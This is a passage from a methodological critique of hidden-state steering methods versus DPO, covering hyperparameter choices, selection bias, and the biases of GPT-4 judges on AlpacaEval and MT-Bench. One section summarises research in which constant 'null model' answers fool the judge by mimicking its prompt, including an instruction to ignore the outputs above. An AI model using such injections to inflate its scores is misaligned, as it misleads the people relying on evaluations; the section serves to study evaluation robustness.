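| RAHF experiments | LoRA, rank 16 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 128 |
| RE-Control experiments | LoRA, rank 8 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 16 |
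| PaLRS experiments, 10,000 pairs | No LoRA rank listed | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.2 | 256 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 40. Each setting has been used successfully somewhere, but it may still be wrong in combination with the others. A rate of $10^{-6}$ is reasonable when all the weights are being trained, but probably too low for a LoRA adapter. Full training over hundreds or thousands of steps commonly uses $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but that is too low for 39 steps.

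Copying the original settings exactly would not have fixed the PaLRS comparison either. With 64 pairs per step, one pass through 10,000 pairs takes 156 steps, and 150 of those would be warm-up. Default settings depend on the amount of data and need adjusting when that amount changes. A few trial runs with different learning rates would have exposed the problem, as would checking whether the DPO model had improved on its starting point.

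The reply also works only if both sides use default settings. All four groups chose at least some settings for their own methods through a search or other tests, and those choices can have a large effect. Reducing RAHF's steering strength from 5 to 1 lowers its AlpacaEval win rate by 13 points or more, which would put it well behind DPO. Comparing an untuned DPO run with a tuned hidden-state method can show that the new method is worth trying, but not which method is better, because nobody knows how well DPO would have done with the same tuning.

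## How the hidden-state methods' settings were chosen

Every hidden-state method has settings to choose, such as the layer to edit and the steering strength. Researchers usually try several combinations and keep the one that scores best. If they report its score on the same questions they used to choose it, that score will tend to be too high. This selection bias can make a method with no effect appear to beat DPO.

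### Why the best of many scores is too high

Part of any test score is luck. Suppose a model can solve 72% of a certain kind of problem, and a researcher tests it on 100 of them. The standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 100}$, or about 4.5 percentage points. The researcher then steers the model in $k$ different ways, none of which makes any real difference. The scores scatter around 72%, and on average the highest exceeds 72% by

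$$\text{gain} = c_k \cdot SE \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. For 20 configurations, $c_k$ is 1.87. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 8.4 points.

Independence is an extreme assumption, because all the configurations answer the same questions, and versions of one model tend to get the same questions right. Wang found that pairing usually halves the variance of a difference, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Steered copies of a single model may well be more strongly correlated. The table gives the expected false gain in points.

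| Configurations tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

With 1,000 problems instead of 100, every figure would be about a third as large. Testing the winner on new problems removes the bias, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over and its score falls back to about 72%. The bias is also small when one configuration is truly much better than the others, because luck then has little influence on which one wins.

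### RAHF's strength and layers

Liu and colleagues published two sweeps for RAHF, one over steering strength and one over layers. In both, they edited every second layer in the range. For comparison, DPO scored 83.68 on AlpacaEval and 56.50 on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Strength | Layers | AlpacaEval, RAHF-SCIT | AlpacaEval, RAHF-Dual | Leaderboard, RAHF-SCIT | Leaderboard, RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
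| 1 | 10 to 20 | 70.28 | 73.74 | 55.78 | 56.10 |
| 5 | 10 to 20 | 87.44 | 86.98 | 57.27 | 56.58 |
| 10 | 10 to 20 | 67.50 | 70.67 | 57.72 | 55.65 |
| 5 | 2 to 12 | 62.40 | 58.32 | not given | not given |
| 5 | 20 to 30 | 76.25 | 26.93 | not given | not given |

On AlpacaEval, RAHF beats DPO at only one of the five settings. At strengths of 1 and 10, RAHF-SCIT does worse than plain SFT on the preferred responses (73.48). If the win rate changed linearly between the tested strengths, both variants would beat DPO only between about 4 and 6. The real curve may be flatter near its peak, which would widen that range, but the sweep tested no other strengths there.

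Liu and colleagues give a reasonable account of how they chose these settings. They say they took RAHF-SCIT's layers and strength of 5 from earlier work on representation engineering by Zou and colleagues, and they present the sweeps as a check on those choices. Their results support this account. RAHF-SCIT has its best leaderboard average at a strength of 10 rather than 5, so they did not simply report the best result on each benchmark. RAHF-Dual also scored well on Mistral-7B, for which they say they kept the same setup.

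Still, the only sweeps they report use the same benchmarks as their main comparison with DPO, and they mention no separate validation set. RAHF-Dual uses only the first 64 tokens of each response because performance fell when they used more, but they don't say what data they tested this on. Its learning rate in the final stage is $9 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for RAHF-SCIT, and they don't explain the difference.

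Even if Liu and colleagues had chosen the best setting by its AlpacaEval score, luck would explain little of its lead over the other settings. With 805 prompts and a win rate of 87%, the standard error is about 1.2 points, while the next-best setting is 11 points behind for RAHF-SCIT and 13 for RAHF-Dual. The same setting would almost certainly win on new prompts. Testing other strengths close to 5 without reporting them could have added about a point to RAHF's win rate, which is less than RAHF's lead of three to four points over DPO.

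In the sweeps, RAHF works well only near the right strength, so a user with a new model or dataset would have to search for it. Their choice of validation test could lead them to a poor setting. For example, someone tuning RAHF-SCIT on the leaderboard would choose a strength of 10, gaining 0.45 points there but losing 20 points on AlpacaEval.

The layer sweep is also hard to interpret because it keeps the strength at 5 for every set of layers. Liu and colleagues explain that differences in activation grow with depth, so the same strength disturbs late layers more. The problem is worse for RAHF-Dual because it subtracts the states of two separate models, which represent the same text differently. Its score of 26.93 could therefore mean that late layers are a bad place to intervene, or only that 5 is too strong there. Testing several strengths at each set of layers would distinguish between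 the two explanations.

### PaLRS's grid search

The appendix to the PaLRS paper lists the best random seed, token position, layer and steering strength for each model, separately for mathematics and code. La Cava and Tagarelli describe these settings as the result of a grid search. For Llama 8B on mathematics, the best settings were seed 245, the fourth token from the end, layer 28 of 32 and a strength of 0.6.

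The four settings may not all have come from test scores. PaLRS has a rule that picks the token position and layer from the activations alone, and the chosen layers are consistent with it. All ten lie between 72% and 88% of the model's depth, as expected if the rule favours layers whose hidden states have large norms and those norms grow with depth. La Cava and Tagarelli say in their limitations section that they searched over data subsets and strengths, so the seed probably determines which 100 preference pairs go into the vector.

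The paper does not state which data the search used to compare settings, or how many settings it tried. It recommends that users tune the strength on held-out data. If the seed and the strength were both chosen that way, the published scores have no selection bias. If they were chosen using the same GSM8K and HumanEval questions as the published scores, the bias could be large.

The published settings hint at the size of the search. The chosen strengths are all multiples of 0.2, and the paper also discusses a strength of 1.0, which suggests that at least five values were tried. The ten chosen seeds are all different. If all ten searches had used the same list of ten seeds, each equally likely to be chosen, this would happen only 0.04% of the time. With a list of 20, it would happen about 7% of the time, and five strengths would then make 100 combinations per search. But each search may have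 drawn its own seeds, in which case we can't infer how many were tried from the fact that the chosen ones differ.

The number of test questions is also uncertain. La Cava and Tagarelli used TinyBenchmarks, a collection of shortened tests, but do not give the number of questions. They seem to have used 100 for HumanEval, because all ten percentage changes they print are exactly what scores in whole hundredths would give. For example, a rise from 0.38 to 0.48 is 26.32%, the printed figure. The full test has 164 questions, which would not produce this pattern unless La Cava and Tagarelli rounded the scores before calculating the changes.

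The GSM8K figures fit less well. A rise from 0.72 to 0.82 would be 13.89%, but the paper reports 13.09%, so the unrounded gain for Llama 8B was about 9.5 points. These scores cannot be simple counts out of 100, although they could come from 100 questions with unequal weights. La Cava and Tagarelli describe gains consistently above 2% as significant. For a model at 0.72, a 2% gain is 1.4 points, or between one and two questions out of 100.

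Assuming 100 equally weighted questions, the 9.5-point gain for Llama 8B is close to the 8.4 points that the best of 20 useless configurations would gain by chance if their errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best would gain about 6 points after 20 tries and 8 after 100. The gain for Llama 8B is larger than all three figures, though smaller than chance would produce in 100 independent tries, so part of it may well be real. The size of that part can't be determined from the published score.

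La Cava and Tagarelli also tested the code vectors on GSM8K, where no one had reason to select them for a high score. Those results give another estimate of how large a gain a search could find by chance. The changes for the five models were about −3.4, −4.8, +3.4, +1.7 and +3.7 points, which average close to zero, with a typical size of 3.5 points. The best of 20 independent draws with that spread would show a gain of about 6.6 points, while the mathematics vectors gained 7.1 points on average. On OLMo, the code vector scored higher on GSM8K than the mathematics vector, at 0.78 against 0.77. Five results are too few to settle the matter, and some of the changes could be real effects of the code vectors on mathematics. But the results suggest that a search over many vectors could find gains of the published size without any special signal from the mathematics pairs.

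La Cava and Tagarelli's plots of score against strength are some evidence that their best scores were not just luck. For every model, they found a range of strengths at which steering beats the unsteered model, and scores generally drop when the strength is too high. If each strength had independent errors, a purely lucky score would be unlikely to have similarly good scores at neighbouring strengths. But neighbouring strengths presumably share the winning seed and the same questions, so they would share much of its luck.

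Selection also favoured DPO and SimPO, because the score used for each was the best from three training-set sizes. If the errors are independent, choosing the best of three adds 3.8 points by chance. This offsets part of any bias in favour of PaLRS, but not all of it if the PaLRS search covered many more than three settings.

### Choosing settings on separate data

The usual remedy is to choose settings on validation data and use the test data only once, for the final score. Kong and colleagues chose RE-Control's settings on validation data. Zhang and colleagues did the same for CAST, and state that no final test example influenced their choice of heads, strength, rank or trained checkpoint. They always used the checkpoint from the last epoch.

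In the audit that cut CAST's summarisation heads from 16 to eight, Zhang and colleagues tested each head at six strengths on 40 posts outside the test set, using the same two-order comparison as in the final test. The human reviewers did not see each head's location in the model. They favoured heads that gave a clear gain with healthy summaries, and marked heads down for factual errors, repetition and unfinished text. Zhang and colleagues then used 40 other posts to choose one strength for all eight controllers, and measured the final win rate on 512 new posts.

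With only 40 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be almost eight points, so the audit could easily have kept some poor heads and dropped better ones. The strength rule picks the smallest value whose win rate is within 0.3 points of the best. But each post scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so averages over 40 posts move in steps of 1.25 points, and the rule only breaks exact ties. These errors do not inflate the published result, because when the test posts are separate, a noisy choice makes the method worse and lowers its test score. The human review is harder to repeat because the reviewers followed general principles rather than a numerical formula.

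For ConFiQA, the question-answering task, Zhang and colleagues picked the strength on 120 separate inputs. Their selection score rewards answers that follow the supplied text, adds a bonus for short exact answers, and subtracts the average length in characters divided by 400. An extra 40 characters on average therefore lowers the score as much as a drop of ten percentage points in correct answers. Even with this preference for brevity, CAST scored zero on exact match with Llama when it edited every token. The selection rule could choose only among the ten strengths they searched, and perhaps none of them would have fixed the problem.

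On IMDb, they avoided choosing a strength by publishing results at all ten. On the other two tasks, they left open whether to edit every token or only the prompt, but choosing between two options introduces little bias.

Zhang and colleagues also controlled for the search itself. In a separate summarisation experiment, they drew random sets of 16 heads and gave them the same training and the same 40-post review as the heads they had picked by measured effect. The best of three random draws won 50.7% of comparisons on GPT-J and 48.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, while the measured heads won 54.6% and 56.1%. The random and measured heads had the same chance to benefit from the search, so the gap is good evidence that the measurements helped. The results on ConFiQA are less consistent. The measured heads again beat all the random draws, but on Llama they lost by 7 points to heads chosen with inference-time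 intervention (ITI), an earlier method that selects heads whose activations best distinguish preferred from rejected responses.

The search was less even for the other hidden-state methods in the main comparison. LoReFT had eight candidate sets of layers for each ConFiQA model. On summarisation, it had only one for GPT-J and two for LION, while CAST had 16 candidate heads and BiPO had seven candidate layers for GPT-J and 14 for LION. LoReFT's weak summarisation results may partly reflect this smaller search.

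A control like the random heads would also suit PaLRS. A researcher could swap the preferred and rejected labels in a random half of the pairs, build vectors from the full shuffled set and run the same search over seeds and strengths. PaLRS rescales its vectors to the length of the average hidden state, so at the same layer and strength the shuffled vectors would change the hidden states by about as much as the real ones. The best score from the shuffled pairs would estimate how much the search gains by chance, and only a gain beyond that would be evidence that the preference data helped.

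## What AlpacaEval and MT-Bench can show

The claim that RAHF outperforms DPO rests largely on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two benchmarks in which GPT-4 judges the answers. A method can lead on either benchmark because its answers are better, because the prompts happen to favor it, or because its answers have a feature, such as length, that GPT-4 tends to reward regardless of quality.

### How the benchmarks produce a score

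AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from several public datasets, including HH-RLHF. Liu and colleagues used the first version, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer from text-davinci-003. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the software shuffles the order of the two before GPT-4 ranks them, and identical answers count as half a win.

AlpacaEval 2.0, released in January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge. It also replaces the first version's yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability of preferring the evaluated model's answer. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. GPT-4 has a win rate of 95.3% in the first version and 23.6% in the second.

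Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its 80 two-turn questions are split evenly across eight categories. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average. GPT-4 sees only one model's answers at a time, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warn that this kind of grading may miss subtle differences between two models.

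### Sampling error on AlpacaEval

With 805 prompts, the unpaired standard error of RAHF's lead over DPO on LLaMA2-7B is about 1.8 points for both variants. The table gives the resulting intervals. It also gives estimates for a paired analysis, which assume that pairing halves the variance, as Wang found it usually does.

| Comparison with DPO | Lead (points) | 95% interval, unpaired | p-value, unpaired | 95% interval, paired (estimated) |
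|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT, LLaMA2-7B | 3.76 | 0.3 to 7.2 | 0.03 | 1.3 to 6.2 |
| RAHF-Dual, LLaMA2-7B | 3.30 | −0.2 to 6.8 | 0.06 | 0.9 to 5.7 |
| RAHF-Dual, Mistral-7B | 2.56 | 0.1 to 5.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 to 4.3 |

The unpaired results are borderline. With pairing, all three leads would probably be significant, so luck in the choice of prompts is not a good explanation for them. GPT-4 probably prefers RAHF's answers to the reference answers a little more often than it prefers DPO's. These intervals don't cover variation from retraining either model, and they don't show why GPT-4 prefers the answers.

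### RAHF's MT-Bench results

On MT-Bench, one RAHF variant is slightly ahead of DPO and the other is behind. The category scores below are averages over both turns.

| Category | DPO | RAHF-Dual | RAHF-SCIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8.150 | 8.075 | 7.075 |
| Roleplay | 7.300 | 7.740 | 7.650 |
| Reasoning | 3.900 | 4.700 | 3.600 |
| Maths | 1.850 | 2.400 | 2.050 |
| Coding | 1.950 | 2.450 | 1.950 |
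| Extraction | 4.450 | 3.765 | 3.850 |
| STEM | 8.675 | 8.050 | 8.500 |
| Humanities | 9.150 | 8.705 | 9.375 |
| Average, first turn | 6.150 | 6.195 | 5.925 |
| Average, second turn | 5.206 | 5.276 | 5.088 |
| Average, both turns | 5.678 | 5.736 | 5.506 |

The main text of the RAHF paper overstates the method's first-turn results on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues write that RAHF had the highest average and the highest score in six of the eight categories, but in their detailed results it leads in only four: roleplay, reasoning, maths and humanities. DPO leads in writing, extraction and STEM, and PPO leads in coding. They also call RAHF notably superior in three categories, including STEM, where DPO scores 9.1 and the better RAHF variant scores 8.7.

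RAHF beats every baseline in four categories only if we take the better of its two variants in each category. Neither variant alone does so in more than three. The paper also says that RAHF surpassed all the baselines on the second turn, which is true of RAHF-Dual's average but not of RAHF-SCIT's.

RAHF-Dual's overall lead of 0.058 is about nine points in total over 160 answers. It leads by 11 points on the maths questions, so without them DPO would be ahead by about 0.01. Both models do very badly at maths, and GPT-4 was not a reliable judge of it. In a test by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. Giving it a reference solution reduced this to three.

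The paper gives no standard errors for MT-Bench, but the category scores allow a rough estimate. The gaps between RAHF-Dual and DPO across the eight categories have a standard deviation of 0.59. Dividing by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 0.21, several times RAHF-Dual's lead over DPO. The same calculation for RAHF-SCIT gives 0.17, about as large as its deficit of 0.172. These estimates are probably too high because they include real differences between categories as well as noise, but even half the standard error for RAHF-Dual would exceed its lead.

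MT-Bench can still detect larger differences. DPO and RAHF-Dual each score at least 0.9 points higher than the model trained with SFT on the preferred responses. LORRA, an earlier representation-engineering method that skips the preference-learning stage, scores only 4.41, which suggests that this stage matters a great deal to RAHF. On Mistral-7B, RAHF-Dual leads DPO by 0.88. If the noise is similar there, the choice of questions can't explain a lead that large, but the DPO model may not have been trained well.

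### The human evaluation

In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, volunteers chose the more helpful, truthful and harmless of two responses for each dialogue, or marked the two as similar. They preferred both RAHF variants to DPO, by 41 wins to 21 for RAHF-SCIT and 35 to 22 for RAHF-Dual.

A sign test is a simple way to check such counts. It leaves out the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. For RAHF-SCIT,

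$$p = 2 \sum_{k=41}^{62} \binom{62}{k} \frac{1}{2^{62}} \approx 0.015$$

RAHF-Dual won 35 of its 57 decided comparisons, giving $p$ of about 0.11. The volunteers' preference for RAHF-SCIT over DPO is therefore statistically significant on these dialogues, but their preference for RAHF-Dual is not.

These p-values assume 100 judgements per comparison. The paper reports six comparisons (two variants of RAHF against HIR, PPO and DPO), and the results of each add up to 100. Six volunteers with 100 dialogues each could mean that one person judged each comparison alone, although Liu and colleagues don't describe how they assigned the work. If so, the sign test is evidence about whether one volunteer would keep preferring RAHF-SCIT on new dialogues, not about whether other people would agree. RAHF-SCIT's better result against DPO might then reflect a different volunteer's taste.

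People disagree often enough that the choice of judge could affect the result. In the MT-Bench study, two human judges who both picked a winner chose the same one 81% of the time. When the researchers included ties, agreement fell to 63%. Having several people judge the same dialogues would have shown how much of RAHF's lead depended on who was judging.

### Longer answers

GPT-4 tends to choose longer answers. In tests reported in AlpacaEval's documentation, when one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the first version's GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time, and people chose it 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority on 62.2% of examples, only seven points below GPT-4's agreement rate.

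Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model can gain from length alone. They scored models on AlpacaEval 2.0 after asking them either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% with its normal prompt to 24.4% when it was asked for detail. An older GPT-4 with its normal prompt scored far lower, at 15.8%.

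To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With the reference model's terms folded into the others, the predicted probability that the judge prefers model $m$ on instruction $x$ is

$$P = \sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_{\text{ref}}}{s}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general quality, $L_m$ and $L_{\text{ref}}$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference. The coefficient $\phi_m$ sets how much length counts. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as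 the reference's.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference on some instruction, but its answer is one standard deviation longer. If $\phi_m$ is 0.6, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and the judge prefers the longer answer with probability $\sigma(0.46)$, or 61%. With length control, the probability is 50%.

The length correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07 for the improvement). Open models trained on preferences fell the most in the ranking. One Mistral model trained with DPO dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, while GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%.

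RAHF's win rates are not corrected for length, and Liu and colleagues do not report the length of any model's answers. RAHF-SCIT's win rate of 87.44% means odds of about 7.0 to 1, and DPO's 83.68% means about 5.1 to 1, so RAHF-SCIT's odds are 36% higher than DPO's. RAHF-Dual's are 30% higher. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, asking for more detail raised the odds of winning by 45% to 80% for five of the six models, so a modest difference in verbosity could produce a lead as large as RAHF's. The two experiments used different versions of the benchmark, but Liu and colleagues used the older judge, which favoured length somewhat more.

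RAHF's undated project page states that a Mistral-7B model aligned with the method had the best result of any 7B model then on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The page doesn't report answer lengths or a length-controlled score, so verbosity could also explain this ranking. By May 2024, Storm-7B, a model trained with a form of DPO that penalises length, had a length-controlled score of 48.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). That is almost level with GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model, so a 7B model can do very well on this benchmark with carefully run DPO.

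Human evaluation doesn't remove length bias, since people also tend to favour longer answers. If RAHF's answers were longer than DPO's, both GPT-4 and the volunteers may have preferred them partly for that reason.

### Constant answers that win

A high win rate does not guarantee that a model answered the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same text whatever the instruction. Their best one had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The same approach scored 9.55 on MT-Bench.

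Constant texts that contained only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The texts that worked imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. On AlpacaEval, the text contained an instruction to ignore the outputs above it, followed by a fake instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. GPT-4 mistook these for the real comparison. It usually picked the first of two identical answers, and the researchers had labelled the fake answers so that this choice counted as a win. This method worked in either order and reached a 76.8% win rate on its own. Adding an opening string, found by random search on other public instructions, contributed the remaining ten points.

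The cheating answers scored higher with length control (86.5%) than without it (76.9%) because they were short.

There is no sign that RAHF or DPO exploited the judge in this way. The examples in the RAHF paper are ordinary answers, and volunteers read RAHF's responses and liked them. The null models show the risk of relying on a score without reading the text, particularly when a method searches for whatever raises it. None of the seven hidden-state methods trains against the AlpacaEval judge, so this risk is smaller for them than the risk from length.

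### Style and correctness

Judges can give too much weight to presentation. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its judges weigh an answer's style more heavily than its content, including its factual accuracy. They also favour lists. When only one answer contained a list, GPT-4 chose it 69% of the time, compared with 61% for people.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this by adding a reworded copy of each list, with no new information, to 23 answers that contained numbered lists. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. This suggests GPT-4 is fairly good at spotting pure repetition. Detecting a false statement in a well-organised answer is harder, because the judge has to know the facts.

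In one example from the RAHF paper, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a website called Lottadigital. The PPO model describes a marketing agency that Michael Lotts founded in 2015. The DPO model describes an award-winning lottery platform based in Malta, and RAHF-Dual also describes a lottery business in Malta. At most one of these accounts can be right, and the models had no way to look the company up. A judge that also doesn't know the company can only compare how complete and professional the answers look.

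Fine-tuning can also teach style much faster than knowledge. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on 77 times as much text raised the MMLU score to 47.1 but the MT-Bench score only to 6.00.

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench rate the aligned models very differently. In this table, the scores for Vicuna and the OpenAI models come from the benchmarks' documentation, and the rest come from Liu and colleagues.

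| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.1 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | 95.3 | 8.99 |
| DPO on LLaMA2-7B | 83.68 | 5.68 |
| RAHF-SCIT on LLaMA2-7B | 87.44 | 5.51 |
| DPO on Mistral-7B | 91.63 | 5.18 |
| RAHF-Dual on Mistral-7B | 94.19 | 6.06 |

Mistral with RAHF scores about one point below GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but it scores below Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench. Part of this gap reflects the prompts, since AlpacaEval consists mainly of simple instructions and MT-Bench includes maths, coding and reasoning. The training data probably contributed too, because UltraFeedback's preference labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Both DPO and RAHF therefore trained on the preferences of the model that later judged them. If that training worked, a high AlpacaEval score would be expected, and it doesn't show that the models are as useful as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

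### Judges in 2025 and 2026

The official AlpacaEval leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu. GPT-4.1 became available as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores cannot be compared with those on the old leaderboard. Klu considers Arena-Hard-Auto and human voting on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, better maintained. Arena-Hard-Auto uses 500 difficult prompts from Arena and, like AlpacaEval, compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model.

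Length-controlled win rates remain in use. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) used them to track a Mistral-7B model through three rounds of preference training. The model's win rate against answers from GPT-4o rose in every round, but its win rate against answers from an older GPT-4 slipped from 38.7% to 38.2% in the last round, and fell by 2.3 points without length control. The paper notes that single training runs can't show whether this was noise or a real plateau. Which version of a model appears best can therefore depend on the reference answers.

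Other researchers have changed which models do the judging. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes replacing a single judge with a panel of different models. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a growing range of models trained specifically to judge, some of which follow explicit scoring rules.

Using more judges does not always give a clear answer. In the Pref-CTRL results, the three judges sometimes disagreed about whether DPO was ahead. Judges also differ in what they can check. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested them on pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one wrong. GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging prompt, chose the correct answer only 56.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, but a judge's agreement with people about style is still weak evidence of how well it detects errors, so researchers need to test the two separately.

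### When a judge's bias cancels out

There is a good case for using model judges. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which both picked a winner, and on 66% when ties were included. Both rates were slightly higher than the experts' agreement with one another. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 matched the majority of human labellers 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single labeller matched against the majority of the others. Human labelling cost about $300 per 1,000 examples, compared with $13.60 for GPT-4.

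Judges are better still at ranking whole models, because errors on individual prompts average out. Across 22 models, GPT-4's win rates had a correlation of 0.94 with people's. Always picking the longest answer gave a correlation of only 0.56 in a smaller test of nine models, so GPT-4's judgments reflect much more than length. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order.

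However, most of these models differ widely in quality, while RAHF and DPO are close. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people close to 100% of the time on pairs of models far apart in quality, but only about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched pairs.

Random errors of this kind shrink a difference between two methods rather than creating one. If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random on a fraction $e$ of the prompts, then

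$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

With $e = 0.3$, a true gap of ten points is measured as four. RAHF's real lead over DPO could therefore be larger than the measured one, if the judge's errors were random. The same effect is a problem for a claim that two methods match, because an unreliable judge makes any two methods look more alike. At this error rate, an equivalence margin of two points on the measured win rates would allow a true difference of five.

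A systematic bias can cancel out if it affects both methods equally. The length regression shows when this happens. Let $d_R$ and $d_D$ be the differences in length between the reference answer and those of RAHF and DPO, measured in standard deviations. If length has the same coefficient $\phi$ for both methods, the gap between them in log-odds on a given instruction, leaving aside its difficulty, is

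$$(\theta_R - \theta_D) + \phi\,\big[\tanh(d_R) - \tanh(d_D)\big]$$

The second term disappears when the two methods produce answers of equal length. It is small when both produce answers much longer than the reference, because tanh is nearly flat there. Any preference GPT-4 has for models trained on its own ratings may also cancel, since RAHF and DPO were both trained on UltraFeedback. Shuffling the order of the answers removes most of the advantage of coming first.

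The bias does not cancel if one method changes length or formatting more than the other. RAHF might, because its steering strength of 5 pushes the model beyond what it learned from the preferred responses. If those responses tend to be longer or contain more lists, RAHF could exaggerate these features along with the useful ones. DPO can also make answers longer, so we can't tell from the methods alone which model would write more.

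The steering-strength experiments fit this explanation but do not prove it. Raising the strength from 1 to 5 added 13 to 17 points to RAHF's AlpacaEval win rates but at most 1.5 points to its averages on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores fixed answers rather than free text. Stronger steering may have improved the writing, which the leaderboard does not measure, or it may have made the answers longer. Counting the words in the answers at each strength would help distinguish the two.

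A judge's bias can hide a difference between two methods even when it affects both equally. If a judge gives higher scores for a confident tone and cannot check facts, two methods with the same tone will get similar scores even when one makes more factual errors.

AlpacaEval's software accepts any model's answers as the reference, so anyone with the answers from RAHF and DPO could have GPT-4 compare them directly instead of comparing each with text-davinci-003. A full run of AlpacaEval 2.0 costs less than $10.

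## Whether results on small, already capable models carry over

A hidden-state method that matches DPO on one model may fall short on another. The comparisons with PPO and DPO all use models that have 8 billion parameters or fewer and had some fine-tuning beforehand. These models could already write roughly the kind of response the preference data favours, which may be why small edits to their hidden states worked as well as they did.

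### Model sizes and starting checkpoints

| Method compared with PPO or DPO | Models | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| RAHF | LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning on dialogues |
| RE-Control | Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning on conversations |
| Pref-CTRL | Vicuna-7B, Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on conversations and instructions |
| PaLRS | Llama 1B, 3B and 8B | SFT and RLHF |
| PaLRS | Mistral 7B | SFT |
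| PaLRS | OLMo 7B | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| CAST, BiPO, LoReFT | GPT-2-large (0.8B), GPT-J-6B, LION-Llama-3-8B | SFT |
| CAST, BiPO, LoReFT | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B | Instruction tuning |

In the CAST paper, Zhang and colleagues also used a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B, but only to compare ways of choosing which attention heads to edit. Their comparisons with DPO use models of at most 8 billion parameters.

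Four of the five models that La Cava and Tagarelli steered with PaLRS had already been through RLHF or DPO, so the steering vector supplemented preference training in those models rather than replacing it. The DPO baseline on OLMo was likewise a second round of DPO, with less room for improvement than the first. This may be another reason, besides the short training schedule, why the baselines barely improved on their starting models. PaLRS's mathematics gain was also smallest on OLMo.

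### The argument for expecting a match

Zhang and colleagues give a general reason to think that hidden-state edits can do the work of DPO. In many settings, they argue, a model can already produce the target behaviour but does not do so reliably. Stretched into a case for expecting a match with DPO, the argument has three premises:

1. The starting model can already produce the preferred behaviour.
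2. Preference training mainly makes that behaviour more reliable.
3. A small change to the hidden states can make it equally reliable.

Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the behaviour is "already reachable", so how widely it applies depends on how common such cases are.

### What the starting model can already do

If a model gives the preferred answer with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, that chance is about 88%. Such a model can already give the preferred answer, but someone who asks once will see it only 10% of the time.

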